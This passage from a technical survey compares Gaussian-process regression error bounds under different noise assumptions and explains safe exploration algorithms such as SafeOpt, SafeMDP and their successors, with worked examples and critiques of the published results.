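The maximum information gain $\gamma_n$ is the largest value of $\tfrac12 \ln\det(I + K/\tau^2)$ over all choices of $n$ inputs. It measures how much $n$ well-placed readings could reveal about the function. In practice, engineers replace it with an upper bound, which makes the error bound more conservative. The theorem also requires an assumed noise variance $\tau^2$ of about 1 or more, commonly $1 + 2/n$, even if the sensor's actual noise variance is far smaller.

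A second version uses the inputs that the learner actually measured, so a computer can evaluate it directly. For $\tau \le 1$ it is

$$\beta_n = B + \frac{R}{\tau}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\big(I + K/\tau^2\big) + 2\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe published this form in 2021, and Fiedler and colleagues trace it to Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis, which machine-learning researchers had rarely used. The noise may depend on the past as long as each error is sub-Gaussian given everything before it. The learner may also choose each input after seeing earlier readings, as safe exploration requires.

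The multiplier $\beta_n$ depends on where the learner measured. With $B = 5$, $R = \tau = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.01$ and 20 readings, $\beta_n$ is about 15 if the inputs are many lengthscales apart and 9.1 if they are all at the same setting. In the second case, $\sigma_n$ at that setting is 0.022, so the error bound is 0.20. A single reading with a hard noise bound of 0.1 gives ±0.1, half the kernel bound from 20 readings. Far from the data, where $\sigma_n = 1$, the kernel bound is 9.1, although $B$ alone already limits the function to ±5. The product $\beta_n\sigma_n$ is loose in both places because it scales the effect of noise by $\sigma_n$, which mostly measures distance from the data.

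### Deterministic bounds for bounded noise

If the noise never exceeds $E$, the failure probability can be zero. Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) set $\tau = E$ and proved the bound with the multiplier

$$\beta_n = \sqrt{B^2 - y^\top (K + E^2 I)^{-1} y + n}.$$

This bound does not use the information gain or assume that errors are independent. The term $n$ covers the case where every error is as large as $E$, so the multiplier grows with the amount of data.

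Maddalena and colleagues also assume a hard noise limit, but start from the bound for exact readings and add the largest shift that the noise could cause. In a one-dimensional test, the average gap between their lower and upper bounds fell from 1.20 with 20 readings to 0.73 with 100 for one of their two models, and from 1.35 to 0.74 for the other. Hashimoto's gap was wider, at 2.14 with 20 readings and 1.41 with 100. Maddalena's method needs distinct inputs and a kernel matrix that can be inverted accurately, which is difficult when inputs lie close together. The error bound also depends on where the readings are taken. With 625 readings of a two-dimensional function, it averaged 2.10 on a regular grid and 3.60 at random locations, with high peaks at the border of the domain. Adding 44 readings along the border reduced the average for random locations to 2.66.

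A new reading can widen these bounds in places. The learner can then keep the intersection of the old and new intervals, because both contain the function's true value. For probabilistic bounds, this is valid only if the bounds hold in all rounds at once with the stated probability.

### Separating lack of data from noise

Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, split the error into two parts and bound each one separately. The mean is a weighted sum of readings, and each reading is a true value plus an error $e_i$, so

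$$|f(x) - \mu_n(x)| \le \Big|f(x) - \sum_i a_i(x) f(z_i)\Big| + \Big|\sum_i a_i(x)\, e_i\Big|.$$

The first part of the error would remain even with a perfect sensor. Reed and colleagues prove that it is at most $\sigma_n(x)\sqrt{B^2 - c}$, where $c$ is the smallest value of $(y - e)^\top (K + \tau^2 I)^{-1}(y - e)$ over all error vectors $e$ within the noise bound. Setting $c = 0$ also gives a valid bound and avoids the minimization over $e$.

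The second part depends on the noise. In the worst case, every error has size $E$ and the same sign as its weight, which gives the deterministic limit $E\sum_i |a_i(x)|$. If the errors are independent and average to zero, they partly cancel, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the smaller limit

$$E\,\|a(x)\|_2\,\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The engineer can now choose $\tau$ freely, and in a one-dimensional example Reed and colleagues got the tightest bounds with values between $E/10$ and $E/5$.

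The next table applies these bounds to the 20 repeated readings, with $E = R = 0.1$ and every reading equal to 1. Reed's rows use $\tau = E/5$.

| Bound | Type of guarantee | Error limit at the measured setting | Error limit far from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | 99%, all inputs | at least 1.2 | at least 5.3 |
| Computable version | 99%, all inputs | 0.20 | 9.1 |
| Hashimoto | Deterministic, all inputs | 0.15 | 6.6 |
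| Reed, deterministic | Deterministic, all inputs | 0.12 | 4.9 |
| Reed, probabilistic | 99%, one input | 0.09 | 4.9 |

Reed and colleagues compared the bounds on simulated systems, including a two-dimensional linear system with a noise bound of 0.1 per output and a five-dimensional car model with a bound of 0.2. They used an ordinary squared exponential kernel and a deep kernel, in which a neural network transforms the inputs before the kernel compares them. The numbers below are averages over 10,000 test points, summed over all outputs, with $\delta = 0.05$ for the probabilistic bounds. The first column of numbers is the real error of the model with $\tau = E/5$.

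| System and kernel | Real error | Reed, deterministic | Hashimoto | Reed, probabilistic | Abbasi-Yadkori | Chowdhury and Gopalan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D linear, ordinary | 0.06 | 0.86 | 1.45 | 0.57 | 5.72 | 7.53 |
| 2D linear, deep | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 2.72 | 3.66 |
| 5D car, ordinary | 0.51 | 10.33 | 11.7 | 5.60 | 14.0 | 22.63 |
| 5D car, deep | 0.06 | 1.48 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 4.34 | 6.82 |

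Even the tightest bound is several times the real error. Reed and colleagues say their probabilistic bound is at least ten times smaller than earlier ones. This is true in the first row, but for the car with an ordinary kernel, their bound is 2.5 times smaller than the one in the Abbasi-Yadkori column. That column also uses a looser formula than the computable version above, replacing the log-determinant with a term that grows in proportion to the number of readings.

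The deep kernel reduces every bound, but it makes $B$ harder to justify. Reed and colleagues reuse the ordinary kernel's norm bound for the deep kernel. They support this with a plausibility argument and numerical checks, but the last row of the table still depends on an assumption that nobody has proved for the trained network.

### The pendulum certificate and the objection to it

Reed and colleagues then certified a simulated pendulum with a fixed controller. They divided the safe region, ±0.5 radians and ±1.1 radians per second, into 1,600 cells and computed an interval for the unknown dynamics in each cell. They used these intervals to construct a stochastic barrier function, which gives an upper bound on the probability of leaving the region. The certified probability of staying safe for one step was 0.999 with their probabilistic bound, 0.923 with their deterministic bound and 0.499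 with Hashimoto's.

Each further step subtracts about the same amount. After ten steps, the probabilistic bound still gives 99.9%, with 95% confidence that the intervals are correct. The deterministic bound drops by 7.7 percentage points per step, to about 23%, and Hashimoto's bound gives no guarantee. All three cases use the same pendulum, controller and data.

In *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026) object that Reed's probabilistic bound is not uniform, although Reed and colleagues present a corollary as a uniform version. The corollary applies the largest error limit in a cell to every state in that cell. Each interval is then wide enough for its own state with 95% probability, but this does not show that all the intervals in the cell are correct at once with 95% probability, because a different set of errors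 could break the bound at each state.

The objection is correct and applies to the pendulum result. The barrier function requires correct intervals at every state in all 1,600 cells, so the proof does not support the 95% confidence attached to the 99.9% figure. The deterministic certificates of 0.923 and about 0.23 are unaffected.

Repairing the certificate would probably not loosen the bound very much. Teutsch and colleagues divide the failure probability among the points of a grid and use the continuity of the kernel to cover the inputs in between. With 1,600 grid points and $\delta = 0.05$, the factor multiplying the noise term increases from 2.7 to about 4.9. The gaps between grid points add a discretization term, which a finer grid reduces. Since the factor depends on the logarithm of the number of points, a grid with a million times as many points would raise it only to about 7. The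 error from lack of data doesn't change. The corrected certificate may therefore still be much better than the deterministic one, but someone would have to recompute it to confirm this.

The general form of the uniform bound, for sub-Gaussian noise, is

$$|f(x) - \mu_n(x)| \le B\sqrt{\sigma_n^2(x) - \tau^2\|a(x)\|_2^2} \;+\; R\,\|a(x)\|_2\sqrt{2\ln\frac{4\pi_n Z}{\delta}} \;+\; \Delta_n,$$

where $Z$ is the number of grid points and $\Delta_n$ is the discretization term. Setting $\pi_n = 1$ gives a bound for one fixed round, and $\pi_n = \pi^2 n^2/6$ covers all rounds. The first term is also sharper than Reed's when $c = 0$. The proof contains a slip in $\Delta_n$. It assumes that the entries of $(K + \tau^2 I)^{-1}$ cannot amplify noise by more than a factor of 1, but for $\tau < 1$ the factor can reach $1/\tau^2$. A finer grid absorbs the difference at a logarithmic cost.

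Both proofs also fix the measured inputs in advance, which is a more serious limitation for exploration. Reed and colleagues start from an existing data set, and Teutsch and colleagues treat the inputs as deterministic. A safe learner chooses its next input after seeing earlier readings, so the weights $a_i(x)$ depend on earlier errors, and an inequality for fixed weights no longer applies. Reed and colleagues suggest updating their bound as data arrive if the noise stays independent of the past, but even then the weights can depend on earlier noise. The multipliers of Chowdhury and Gopalan and of Abbasi-Yadkori, as well as all the deterministic bounds, do cover inputs chosen this way.

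### Noise with limited energy

Independence is difficult to ensure in real experiments. A sensor that drifts with temperature, for example, produces errors that are similar from one reading to the next. Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, assume only that the squared errors have a limited sum,

$$\sum_{i=1}^n e_i^2 \le \Gamma^2.$$

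The errors may be correlated, biased or chosen by an adversary. For any $\tau > 0$, the true value then lies within $\beta_\tau\,\sigma_n(x)$ of the mean, where

$$\beta_\tau^2 = B^2 + \frac{\Gamma^2}{\tau^2} - y^\top (K + \tau^2 I)^{-1} y.$$

The mean and $\sigma_n$ also depend on $\tau$. Lahr and colleagues prove that choosing the best $\tau$ separately for each input and for the upper and lower bounds gives exactly the worst case that the assumptions allow. Computing the bound therefore requires searching over only one number. The search can safely stop early because every $\tau$ gives a valid bound.

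If each error has a hard limit $E$, then $\Gamma^2 = nE^2$ is a valid choice. Setting $\tau = E$ reproduces Hashimoto's formula, so optimizing over $\tau$ gives a bound that is at least as tight. But the energy limit is looser than the individual limits. With 100 readings and $E = 0.01$, it allows a single error of 0.1, ten times the real limit, if the others are zero. Scharnhorst and colleagues (2023) had already found the optimal bounds for individually limited errors. Their method gives tighter intervals, but it requires solving an optimization problem for each input. The problem grows with the number of readings, and the result is valid only if the solver reaches the optimum.

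Lahr and colleagues compared their energy bounds with a 99% probabilistic bound on random functions, using up to 1,000 readings with errors of at most 0.01. With few readings, the energy bounds were much tighter. With more readings, they levelled off while the probabilistic bound kept shrinking, because extra readings of the same region add little information if all the errors may have the same sign. The probabilistic bound would also keep shrinking if the sensor had a constant offset, and would then settle around a wrong value. Their method needs distinct inputs, so a learner cannot apply it to repeated readings at one setting.

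### The price of weaker noise assumptions

Teutsch and colleagues cover bounded, sub-Gaussian, sub-exponential and variance-bounded noise, with each class containing the one before it. Sub-exponential noise satisfies a condition like the sub-Gaussian one, with $\nu$ in place of $R$, but only for $|\lambda| < 1/\alpha$, so large errors can be more frequent. Variance-bounded noise only needs a standard deviation of at most $s$. The table gives the noise term for one fixed round with $\delta = 0.01$, without the discretization term. Here $\|a\|_2$ is the length of the weight vector at $x$ and $\|a\|_\infty$ is its largest entry in absolute value.

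| Noise class | Noise term, 1,000 grid points | Noise term, 1,000,000 grid points |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded by $E$ | $5.1\,E\,\Vert a\Vert_2$ | $6.3\,E\,\Vert a\Vert_2$ |
| Sub-Gaussian | $5.1\,R\,\Vert a\Vert_2$ | $6.3\,R\,\Vert a\Vert_2$ |
| Sub-exponential | larger of $5.1\,\nu\,\Vert a\Vert_2$ and $25.8\,\alpha\,\Vert a\Vert_\infty$ | larger of $6.3\,\nu\,\Vert a\Vert_2$ and $39.6\,\alpha\,\Vert a\Vert_\infty$ |
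| Variance-bounded | $447\,s\,\Vert a\Vert_2$ | $14{,}142\,s\,\Vert a\Vert_2$ |

Most of the jump in the last row comes from requiring the bound to hold at all 1,000 points at once. For a single point, the factors would be 3.3 for sub-Gaussian noise and 10 for variance-bounded noise. Under sub-Gaussian noise, the probability of a large error falls exponentially with the square of the error, so a slightly larger factor covers all the points. A variance limit gives only Chebyshev's inequality, where the bound on that probability falls as the inverse square of the factor, so the factor has to grow with the square root of the number of points.

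Knowing the variance is much more useful in combination with a hard limit on the noise. For noise bounded by $E$ with standard deviation at most $s$, Bernstein's inequality gives a noise term of $5.1\,s\,\|a\|_2 + 8.6\,E\,\|a\|_\infty$ on the same 1,000 grid points. Suppose $E = 0.1$ and $s = 0.02$, and the learner takes 1,000 readings at one setting. The noise term is 0.016 using the hard limit alone and 0.004 using both the limit and the standard deviation. With only 20 readings, the two terms are 0.11 and 0.07, compared with the noise limit of ±0.1 for a single reading.

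To see how much the bounds matter for control, Teutsch and colleagues simulated a system with one state,

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + u_t - 1 + f(x_t), \qquad f(x) = e^{-x^2}\sin(10x),$$

with $f$ unknown to the controller. The next state had to be at least $0.05x_t$, and the action could not exceed 2.05 in size. The controller replaced $f(x_t)$ with its lower bound, and the experiment measured at how many of 1,000 test states between −2 and 2 it still found an action that satisfied the constraint. Near $x = -2$, even the largest allowed action leaves a margin of only about 0.15, so a bound looser than that rules out every action. At $x = 0$ the margin is about 1.05.

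With $B = 1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the Abbasi-Yadkori bound gave the lowest success rate. A bound by Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, whose noise factor grows with the square root of the number of readings, led the new bound by less than 1.1% when data were scarce. The new bound overtook it as readings accumulated, and after 1,000 readings it certified actions at more states than the other bounds and had costs close to those of a controller that knew $f$. The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to Abbasi-Yadkori because it uses a version of that bound that counts the log-determinant twice, which can inflate the noise term by up to about 40%. Lahr and colleagues used the same inflated version. The success rate measures only conservatism, so a bound too narrow to be valid would have scored even higher.

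Teutsch and colleagues repeated the experiment with chi-squared noise, which produces large errors too often to be sub-Gaussian. The sub-exponential bound let the controller act at 71.6% of the test states by the end. The variance-only bound never certified any action. Another bound, which discards very large readings and needs a known limit on $f$, worked at first. Its success rate fell to zero after 50 readings because its noise term grew with the data.

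## Expanding a safe set from a known safe starting point

In safe exploration, a learner uses an error bound to draw conclusions from its readings, and it may take the next reading only at a point it has already certified as safe. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that starts from a few safe points and certifies more as it takes measurements.

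### One round of SafeOpt

SafeOpt searches a finite set of settings for the one with the highest reward. The same unknown function $f$ measures both reward and safety. For example, a therapist who stimulates an injured spinal cord wants the strongest muscle response and must avoid settings whose response falls below a threshold $h$. The proof assumes a known RKHS norm bound $B$, a known Lipschitz constant $L$, noise that averages to zero given the past and never exceeds a fixed size, and an initial set $S_0$ of safe settings.

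After $n$ readings, the algorithm does the following.

1. It computes a GP interval for every setting, $Q_n(x) = [\mu_n(x) - \beta_n\sigma_n(x),\; \mu_n(x) + \beta_n\sigma_n(x)]$, with a multiplier $\beta_n$ large enough for a uniform bound over all rounds.
2. It intersects this interval with all earlier ones, $C_n(x) = C_{n-1}(x) \cap Q_n(x)$. At the start, $C_0(x)$ is $[h, \infty)$ for settings in $S_0$ and the whole real line elsewhere. Let $\ell_n(x)$ and $u_n(x)$ be the ends of $C_n(x)$, and $w_n(x)$ its width.
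3. It updates the certified safe set with the Lipschitz constant:
$$S_n = \bigcup_{x \in S_{n-1}} \{x' : \ell_n(x) - L\,d(x, x') \ge h\},$$
where $d$ is the distance between two settings.
4. It picks out two kinds of useful settings in $S_n$. A potential maximizer could still be the best one, because its upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in $S_n$. A potential expander could enlarge the set, because $u_n(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$ for some $x'$ outside $S_n$.
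5. Among all potential maximizers and expanders, it measures the setting with the widest interval.

Suppose there are six settings, numbered 1 to 6, with $h = 1$ and $L = 1$ per step, and the learner has certified the first three as safe.

| Setting | Interval for $f$ | Width | Potential maximizer | Potential expander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 to 3.4 | 0.4 | yes | no |
| 2 | 2.0 to 2.8 | 0.8 | no | no |
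| 3 | 1.2 to 3.6 | 2.4 | yes | yes |

The learner measures setting 3 rather than setting 2, because setting 2 can't beat setting 1, and even a value of 2.8 at setting 2 would certify only settings within 1.8 steps, which excludes setting 4. If the interval at setting 3 shrinks to between 2.3 and 2.9, the new lower bound certifies everything within 1.3 steps, so setting 4 joins the safe set. If it shrinks to between 1.2 and 1.8 instead, even the upper bound would be too low to certify a neighbour, and the set stops growing.

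### The safety proof

Assume that all the intervals are correct, meaning that $f(x)$ lies in $C_n(x)$ for every setting and every round. The claim is that each $S_n$ contains only safe settings. This is true of $S_0$ by assumption. Now suppose it is true of $S_{n-1}$, so that the next measurement from that set is safe. Any $x'$ in $S_n$ has some $x$ in $S_{n-1}$ with $\ell_n(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$, and therefore

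$$f(x') \ge f(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge \ell_n(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h.$$

If the intervals are all correct, then by induction the learner never measures an unsafe setting. They are all correct with probability at least $1-\delta$, so the whole run is safe with at least that probability, however long it lasts.

The intersection in step 2 ensures that lower bounds never fall, so a setting that once certified another still does so in every later round, and the set never shrinks. Safety doesn't depend on how the learner chooses among the certified settings, but a poor selection rule can stop the set from expanding. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always measures the certified setting with the highest upper bound. On 100 random functions, with 100 starting points each, the simpler rule did worse on average because it sometimes ignored low-reward settings at the edge of the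 set, which it needed to measure to expand the set.

The learner can also certify $x'$ from the GP lower bound at $x'$, without using the Lipschitz constant. Sui and colleagues recommend adding this check to step 3 to make the algorithm less sensitive to the choice of $L$, and they note that in practice it can replace the Lipschitz rule.

### What the learner can reach

No algorithm that explores safely can promise to find the best safe setting overall. To define a fair benchmark, Sui and colleagues asked which settings a learner could certify if it knew $f$ to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ on its current set $S$:

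$$R_\varepsilon(S) = S \cup \{x : f(x') - \varepsilon - L\,d(x',x) \ge h \text{ for some } x' \in S\}.$$

Applying this operator again and again, starting from $S_0$, eventually gives a set that no longer grows, $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$. This is the safely reachable set, and $f^*_\varepsilon$ is the highest value of $f$ in it. The theorem says that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every measurement is safe and, after at most $n^*$ measurements, the certified setting with the highest lower bound has a value of at least $f^*_\varepsilon - \varepsilon$. Here $n^*$ is the smallest whole number with

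$$\frac{n^*}{\beta_{n^*}^2\,\gamma_{n^*}} \ge \frac{8\,\big(|\bar R_0(S_0)| + 1\big)}{\varepsilon^2 \ln(1 + \sigma^{-2})},$$

where $\gamma_n$ is the maximum information gain, $\sigma$ is the noise level and $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$ is the number of settings that are reachable with zero tolerance.

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) gives the proof in detail. As long as $S_n$ stays the same, the potential maximizers and expanders can only become fewer. The learner keeps measuring the most uncertain of them, so eventually all their intervals are at most $\varepsilon$ wide. Suppose some uncertified $x$ then belongs to $R_\varepsilon(S_n)$. Some certified $z$ must satisfy $f(z) - \varepsilon - L\,d(z,x) \ge h$. The upper bound at $z$ is at least $f(z)$, so $z$ is a potential expander and its interval is at most $\varepsilon$ wide. The lower bound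 at $z$ is therefore at least $f(z) - \varepsilon$, which is enough to certify $x$, a contradiction. So the set either grows or already covers everything reachable at tolerance $\varepsilon$. It can grow at most as many times as there are reachable settings, which is why their number appears in the formula.

The time limit is far too loose for planning an experiment. With 100 reachable settings, $\varepsilon = \sigma = 0.1$, a multiplier of only 2 and an information gain of only 5, it is about 350,000 measurements, and the theorem's multiplier is much larger than 2. Sui and colleagues ran their tests for 100 to 300 measurements.

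The reachable set can also leave out settings that are safe. If $x$ certifies $x'$ through the Lipschitz constant, it also certifies every point in between, so the learner can never jump across an unsafe gap. Suppose that controller gains from 0 to 2 and from 3 to 5 are safe and the best gain is 4. A learner that starts at 1 will never try it, however many measurements it takes. The learner can also get stuck within a connected safe region if some settings are only slightly above the threshold. On a grid with a spacing of 0.05, with $L = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a setting has to lie at least $0.05 + 3 \times 0.05 = 0.20$ above the threshold to certify its neighbour. If the way to the best setting leads through a long stretch that is only 0.15 above the threshold, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner will get through, although every setting on the way is safe.

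*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines reachability with the GP's confidence intervals instead of a Lipschitz constant. In principle, this can certify points on the far side of a gap if the kernel correlates their values strongly enough with the measured ones. *GoSafe* (2021) looks for separate safe regions by starting experiments outside the certified set and stopping them early if necessary.

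### Tests, and a crash that the constraint allowed

Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on two sets of recorded real-world data, where the assumptions are not guaranteed to hold. One came from 351 spinal stimulations of injured rats. The other contained film ratings, and a film counted as unsafe if the user disliked it. A standard optimizer without a safety rule soon made unsafe choices on both data sets. SafeOpt did so very rarely and still explored a large part of the reachable set.

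Using one function for both reward and safety is often a mistake in robotics. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig tuned the controller of a real quadrotor to move to a new position as quickly as possible. When the only constraint was a minimum level of performance, the algorithm certified very aggressive settings that amplified the sensor noise, and the experiment ended in a serious crash. Even a correct certificate would not have prevented the crash, because the constraint did not describe what makes a flight safe.

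Their extension, SafeOpt-MC, treats the reward and any number of safety functions as separate unknowns and allows zero-mean sub-Gaussian noise. A setting must be certified for every constraint, but each constraint can be certified using a different setting already in the safe set. With an added limit of 0.5 radians per second on the quadrotor's angular velocity, the algorithm stopped before it reached the dangerous settings and improved performance by increasing the damping instead.

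### Moving agents and safe return

SafeOpt can try any certified setting next, but a rover has to drive to a certified place on a map and be able to leave it again. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extends SafeOpt to this case with an algorithm called SafeMDP. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a set of states with actions that lead from one state to another. In SafeMDP the transitions are known and deterministic, and only the safety function is unknown. The assumptions about the noise, $B$ and $L$ are the same as for SafeOpt.

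The algorithm keeps two sets. The set $S_n$ contains the states whose safety value is high enough according to the Lipschitz rule. The smaller set $\hat S_n$ contains the states that the agent may actually visit. To enter $\hat S_n$, a state must meet three conditions:

- it belongs to $S_n$;
- one action leads to it from a state in $\hat S_{n-1}$;
- a path of any length, running only through $S_n$, leads from it back to $\hat S_{n-1}$.

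A ledge inside a crater can meet the first two conditions and still fail the third if the rover can drop down to it but every way back is too steep. The return path may use states the rover has not visited yet, as long as they belong to $S_n$.

In each round, the agent drives to the most uncertain potential expander along the shortest safe path and takes a reading there. If any two states in $S_0$ are connected by a safe path, the same is true of every later $\hat S_n$, so the agent always has a safe next move. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every state along the whole journey is safe, and after a finite number of readings

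$$\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0) \subseteq \hat S_n \subseteq \bar R_0(S_0),$$

where the operator $R_\varepsilon$ now includes the conditions on reaching a state and returning from it. The agent therefore explores everything that it can safely reach at tolerance $\varepsilon$, and nothing that would be out of reach with perfect knowledge.

Turchetta and colleagues simulated a rover using terrain data from a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre cells. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30°, and the algorithm required every move to stay below 25°, a climb of 0.47 metres per cell. The area had a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. Each method ran for 525 rounds or until its first unsafe action.

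| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | No unsafe action; explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
| SafeMDP without expanders | No unsafe action; explored only a small part of the area |
| No safe-return condition | Soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target |
| No safety threshold | Crossed the rim of the crater and attempted an unsafe action |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe action after some exploration |

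The comparison shows that each part of the algorithm is useful, but the theorem does not cover this run. The rover used a fixed value of 2 for the squared confidence multiplier. For $\delta = 0.05$, the theorem's formula would set it to more than 8,000 times the information gain in the first round, making the confidence intervals so wide that the rover would hardly move. Turchetta and colleagues chose the smaller value to aim for safety in each round separately, rather than over the whole run. They also had to tune the GP to get both safety and good exploration on a grid this coarse. The result shows that the method can work on one map with well-chosen settings.

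### A cheaper method without a norm bound

GP updates become slow as data accumulate, because their computing time grows with the cube of the number of readings. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* replaces the GP with the kind of local average that Baumann and colleagues used. Its algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, treats the reward and safety functions as unknown and the deterministic transitions as known. The noise must be zero-mean and sub-Gaussian given the past. The engineer must know a Lipschitz constant for each function but no longer has to supply an RKHS norm bound.

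If all $N$ readings within the averaging distance $\lambda$ of a state count equally, the error there is at most

$$L\lambda + \sigma\,\frac{\sqrt{1+N}}{N}\,\sqrt{2\ln\!\Big(\frac{2|\mathcal{S}|}{\delta}\sqrt{1+N}\Big)},$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. Unlike the bound of Baumann and colleagues, this one holds for both functions, at all states and all times at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. When a new reading arrives, the algorithm only has to update a few running sums for the states nearby, so the time per update doesn't grow with the amount of data.

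Averaging leaves an error that more readings can't remove. A test on a 20 by 20 grid used $L = 0.08$, $\lambda = 1$, $\sigma = 0.04$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The error bound is then 0.33 with one reading, 0.14 with ten and 0.10 with 100, and it can't fall below $L\lambda = 0.08$. The estimate can be 0.08 too low, the algorithm subtracts another 0.08 to get a lower bound, and extending that bound to the next cell lowers it by 0.08 more. In the worst case, a state must therefore lie 0.24 above the threshold before the algorithm can certify its neighbour, however often the agent measures that state. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces this margin, but then fewer readings count towards each average.

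The safety proof uses the same induction as SafeOpt's, with added conditions on reaching and returning. After exploring, the agent collects reward inside the certified set, and its policy comes within $2\bar\beta/(1-\gamma)$ of the best one, where $\bar\beta$ is any chosen error level above $L\lambda$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For the test values, with $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is more than 16, while a reward of 1 at every step would add up to 100. The planner considers only certified states, so the guarantee doesn't cover better policies that need a safe state outside the set. There is also no theorem like SafeMDP's guaranteeing that the certified set covers the reachable one.

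On a simulated Mars map of 40 by 40 cells, CoLSAFE-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds without a violation, while a GP-based method took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. The paper also reports that CoLSAFE-MDP certified 1,979 safe states, against 674 for the other method. The map has only 1,600 cells, a sixth of them unsafe, so 1,979 can't be a count of different safe states, though this doesn't affect the speed advantage. The safety result depends on $L$, which the test reused unchanged from the artificial grid. On the Mars map, $L = 0.08$ means that a cell next to one with a 29° slope can't have a slope below about 25°, and real terrain can easily be rougher than that.

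### Random transitions

A rover on sand may skid into a cell next to the one it was aiming for. SafeMDP plans its return along a single path, so one skid can put the rover somewhere with no certified way back. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case. Both the safety function and the function that measures how well a state serves the task are unknown, but the algorithm learns only the safety function and uses a heuristic to move towards its goal. It assumes that all transition probabilities are known, and its GP assumes normally distributed measurement noise. The method also needs an RKHS norm bound, which serves as the Lipschitz constant too because the kernel defines the distance between states.

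To find the states with a safe return, the algorithm starts with all states it has certified as safe. It then removes every state that has no suitable action. A suitable action is certain to keep the robot inside the remaining set and has some chance of moving it closer to the old safe set. Removing one state can make another state's action unsuitable, so the algorithm repeats this step until nothing changes. From any remaining state, the robot has at least some probability $p > 0$ of returning to the old safe set within a fixed number of moves. After $k$ attempts of that length, the probability that it has not returned is at most $(1-p)^k$, which goes to zero as $k$ grows. The robot stays on certified states throughout.

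The requirement for entering a new state is equally strict, since every state the robot could land in must be safe and allow a return. In one test, the action "up" moved the robot straight up with probability 0.35 and to each of the two upper diagonal cells with probability 0.325. The robot may then go up only if all three cells qualify, so it can't enter a safe corridor one cell wide that it would drive through under SafeMDP.

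Shinde and colleagues ran 80 trials with these transitions in eight simulated environments, and their method reached the goal every time without a violation. They compared it with GoOSE, a successor to SafeMDP that explores towards a goal. In each round, GoOSE expands its sets until they stop changing, while SafeMDP expands them by one step, according to the survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021). GoOSE ignores randomness in the transitions, and it violated the constraint in 65% of the trials, even though Shinde and colleagues let it check its next intended state and plan again. Their method's 80 trials without a violation are good evidence of a large improvement, but they are still consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 3.7% at 95% confidence.

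The method for continuous spaces is weaker because no action keeps the robot inside a bounded set with certainty if its position after a move follows a normal distribution. Shinde and colleagues therefore drop the safe-return condition. They approximate the safety value at the random landing point by a normal distribution and check its upper confidence limit. In 425 runs, this version reached the goal in 70% and violated the constraint in 6.8%, while the baseline reached the goal in 42% and violated the constraint in 50%. They attribute the violations mainly to poorly chosen GP parameters. Letting the robot shrink its confidence multiplier whenever it got stuck raised the success rate to 88%, but also raised the violation rate to 9.9%.

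They used the continuous version to have a simulated robot arm push its way past containers of unknown weight without tipping them too far. The assumed randomness represented the unknown physics of each push. With an assumed variance of 0.000175, the arm succeeded in 82% of 55 trials and tipped a container too far in 3.6%. With a variance of 0.0002, it succeeded in 76% and never tipped a container too far.

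### Unknown dynamics

In all of these algorithms, the agent knows where an action leads, or at least how likely each outcome is. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues) instead treats the dynamics $f(s,a)$ as unknown. A state counts as safe if the agent can certainly get back from it to the initial set $S_0$, so there is no separate safety function to learn. The agent observes its state without noise and knows the Lipschitz constants $L_s$ for changes of state and $L_a$ for changes of action.

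If action $a'$ once led from $s'$ to $s''$, then action $a$ from state $s$ must end within a distance of

$$L_s\,d(s, s') + L_a\,d(a, a')$$

of $s''$. Each past transition gives such a ball, and the true outcome lies in all of them at once. A new state joins the safe set when it has an action for which the whole intersection lies inside the current set. The agent then certainly lands in a state from which it already knows a way home, so the guarantee is deterministic. With $L_s = 3$, as in one of their simulations, a transition observed 0.2 away under the same action fixes the outcome to within 0.6.

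Bıyık and colleagues expected the deterministic guarantee not to hold under disturbances. Given a hard bound $w$ on the disturbance, the balls would stay valid if every radius grew by $2w$, to cover the disturbance in both the old transition and the new one. But the agent could not rely on repeating a known path exactly, so it would also need a way back that tolerates disturbances.

They tested the algorithm only on two simulated systems, each with a one-dimensional state. In one, a robot jumps on hilly ground, and the largest possible safe set runs from −6.6 to 6.6. A version that always chose the action expected to expand the safe set most reached −6.2 on one side, but stayed near that edge and never got beyond 1.7 on the other. Choosing actions by how much they reduced total uncertainty about all outcomes per move needed worked better, but none of the methods had certified the largest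 possible safe set after 600 actions.

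## Proving that a region is never left: Lyapunov and barrier functions on a grid

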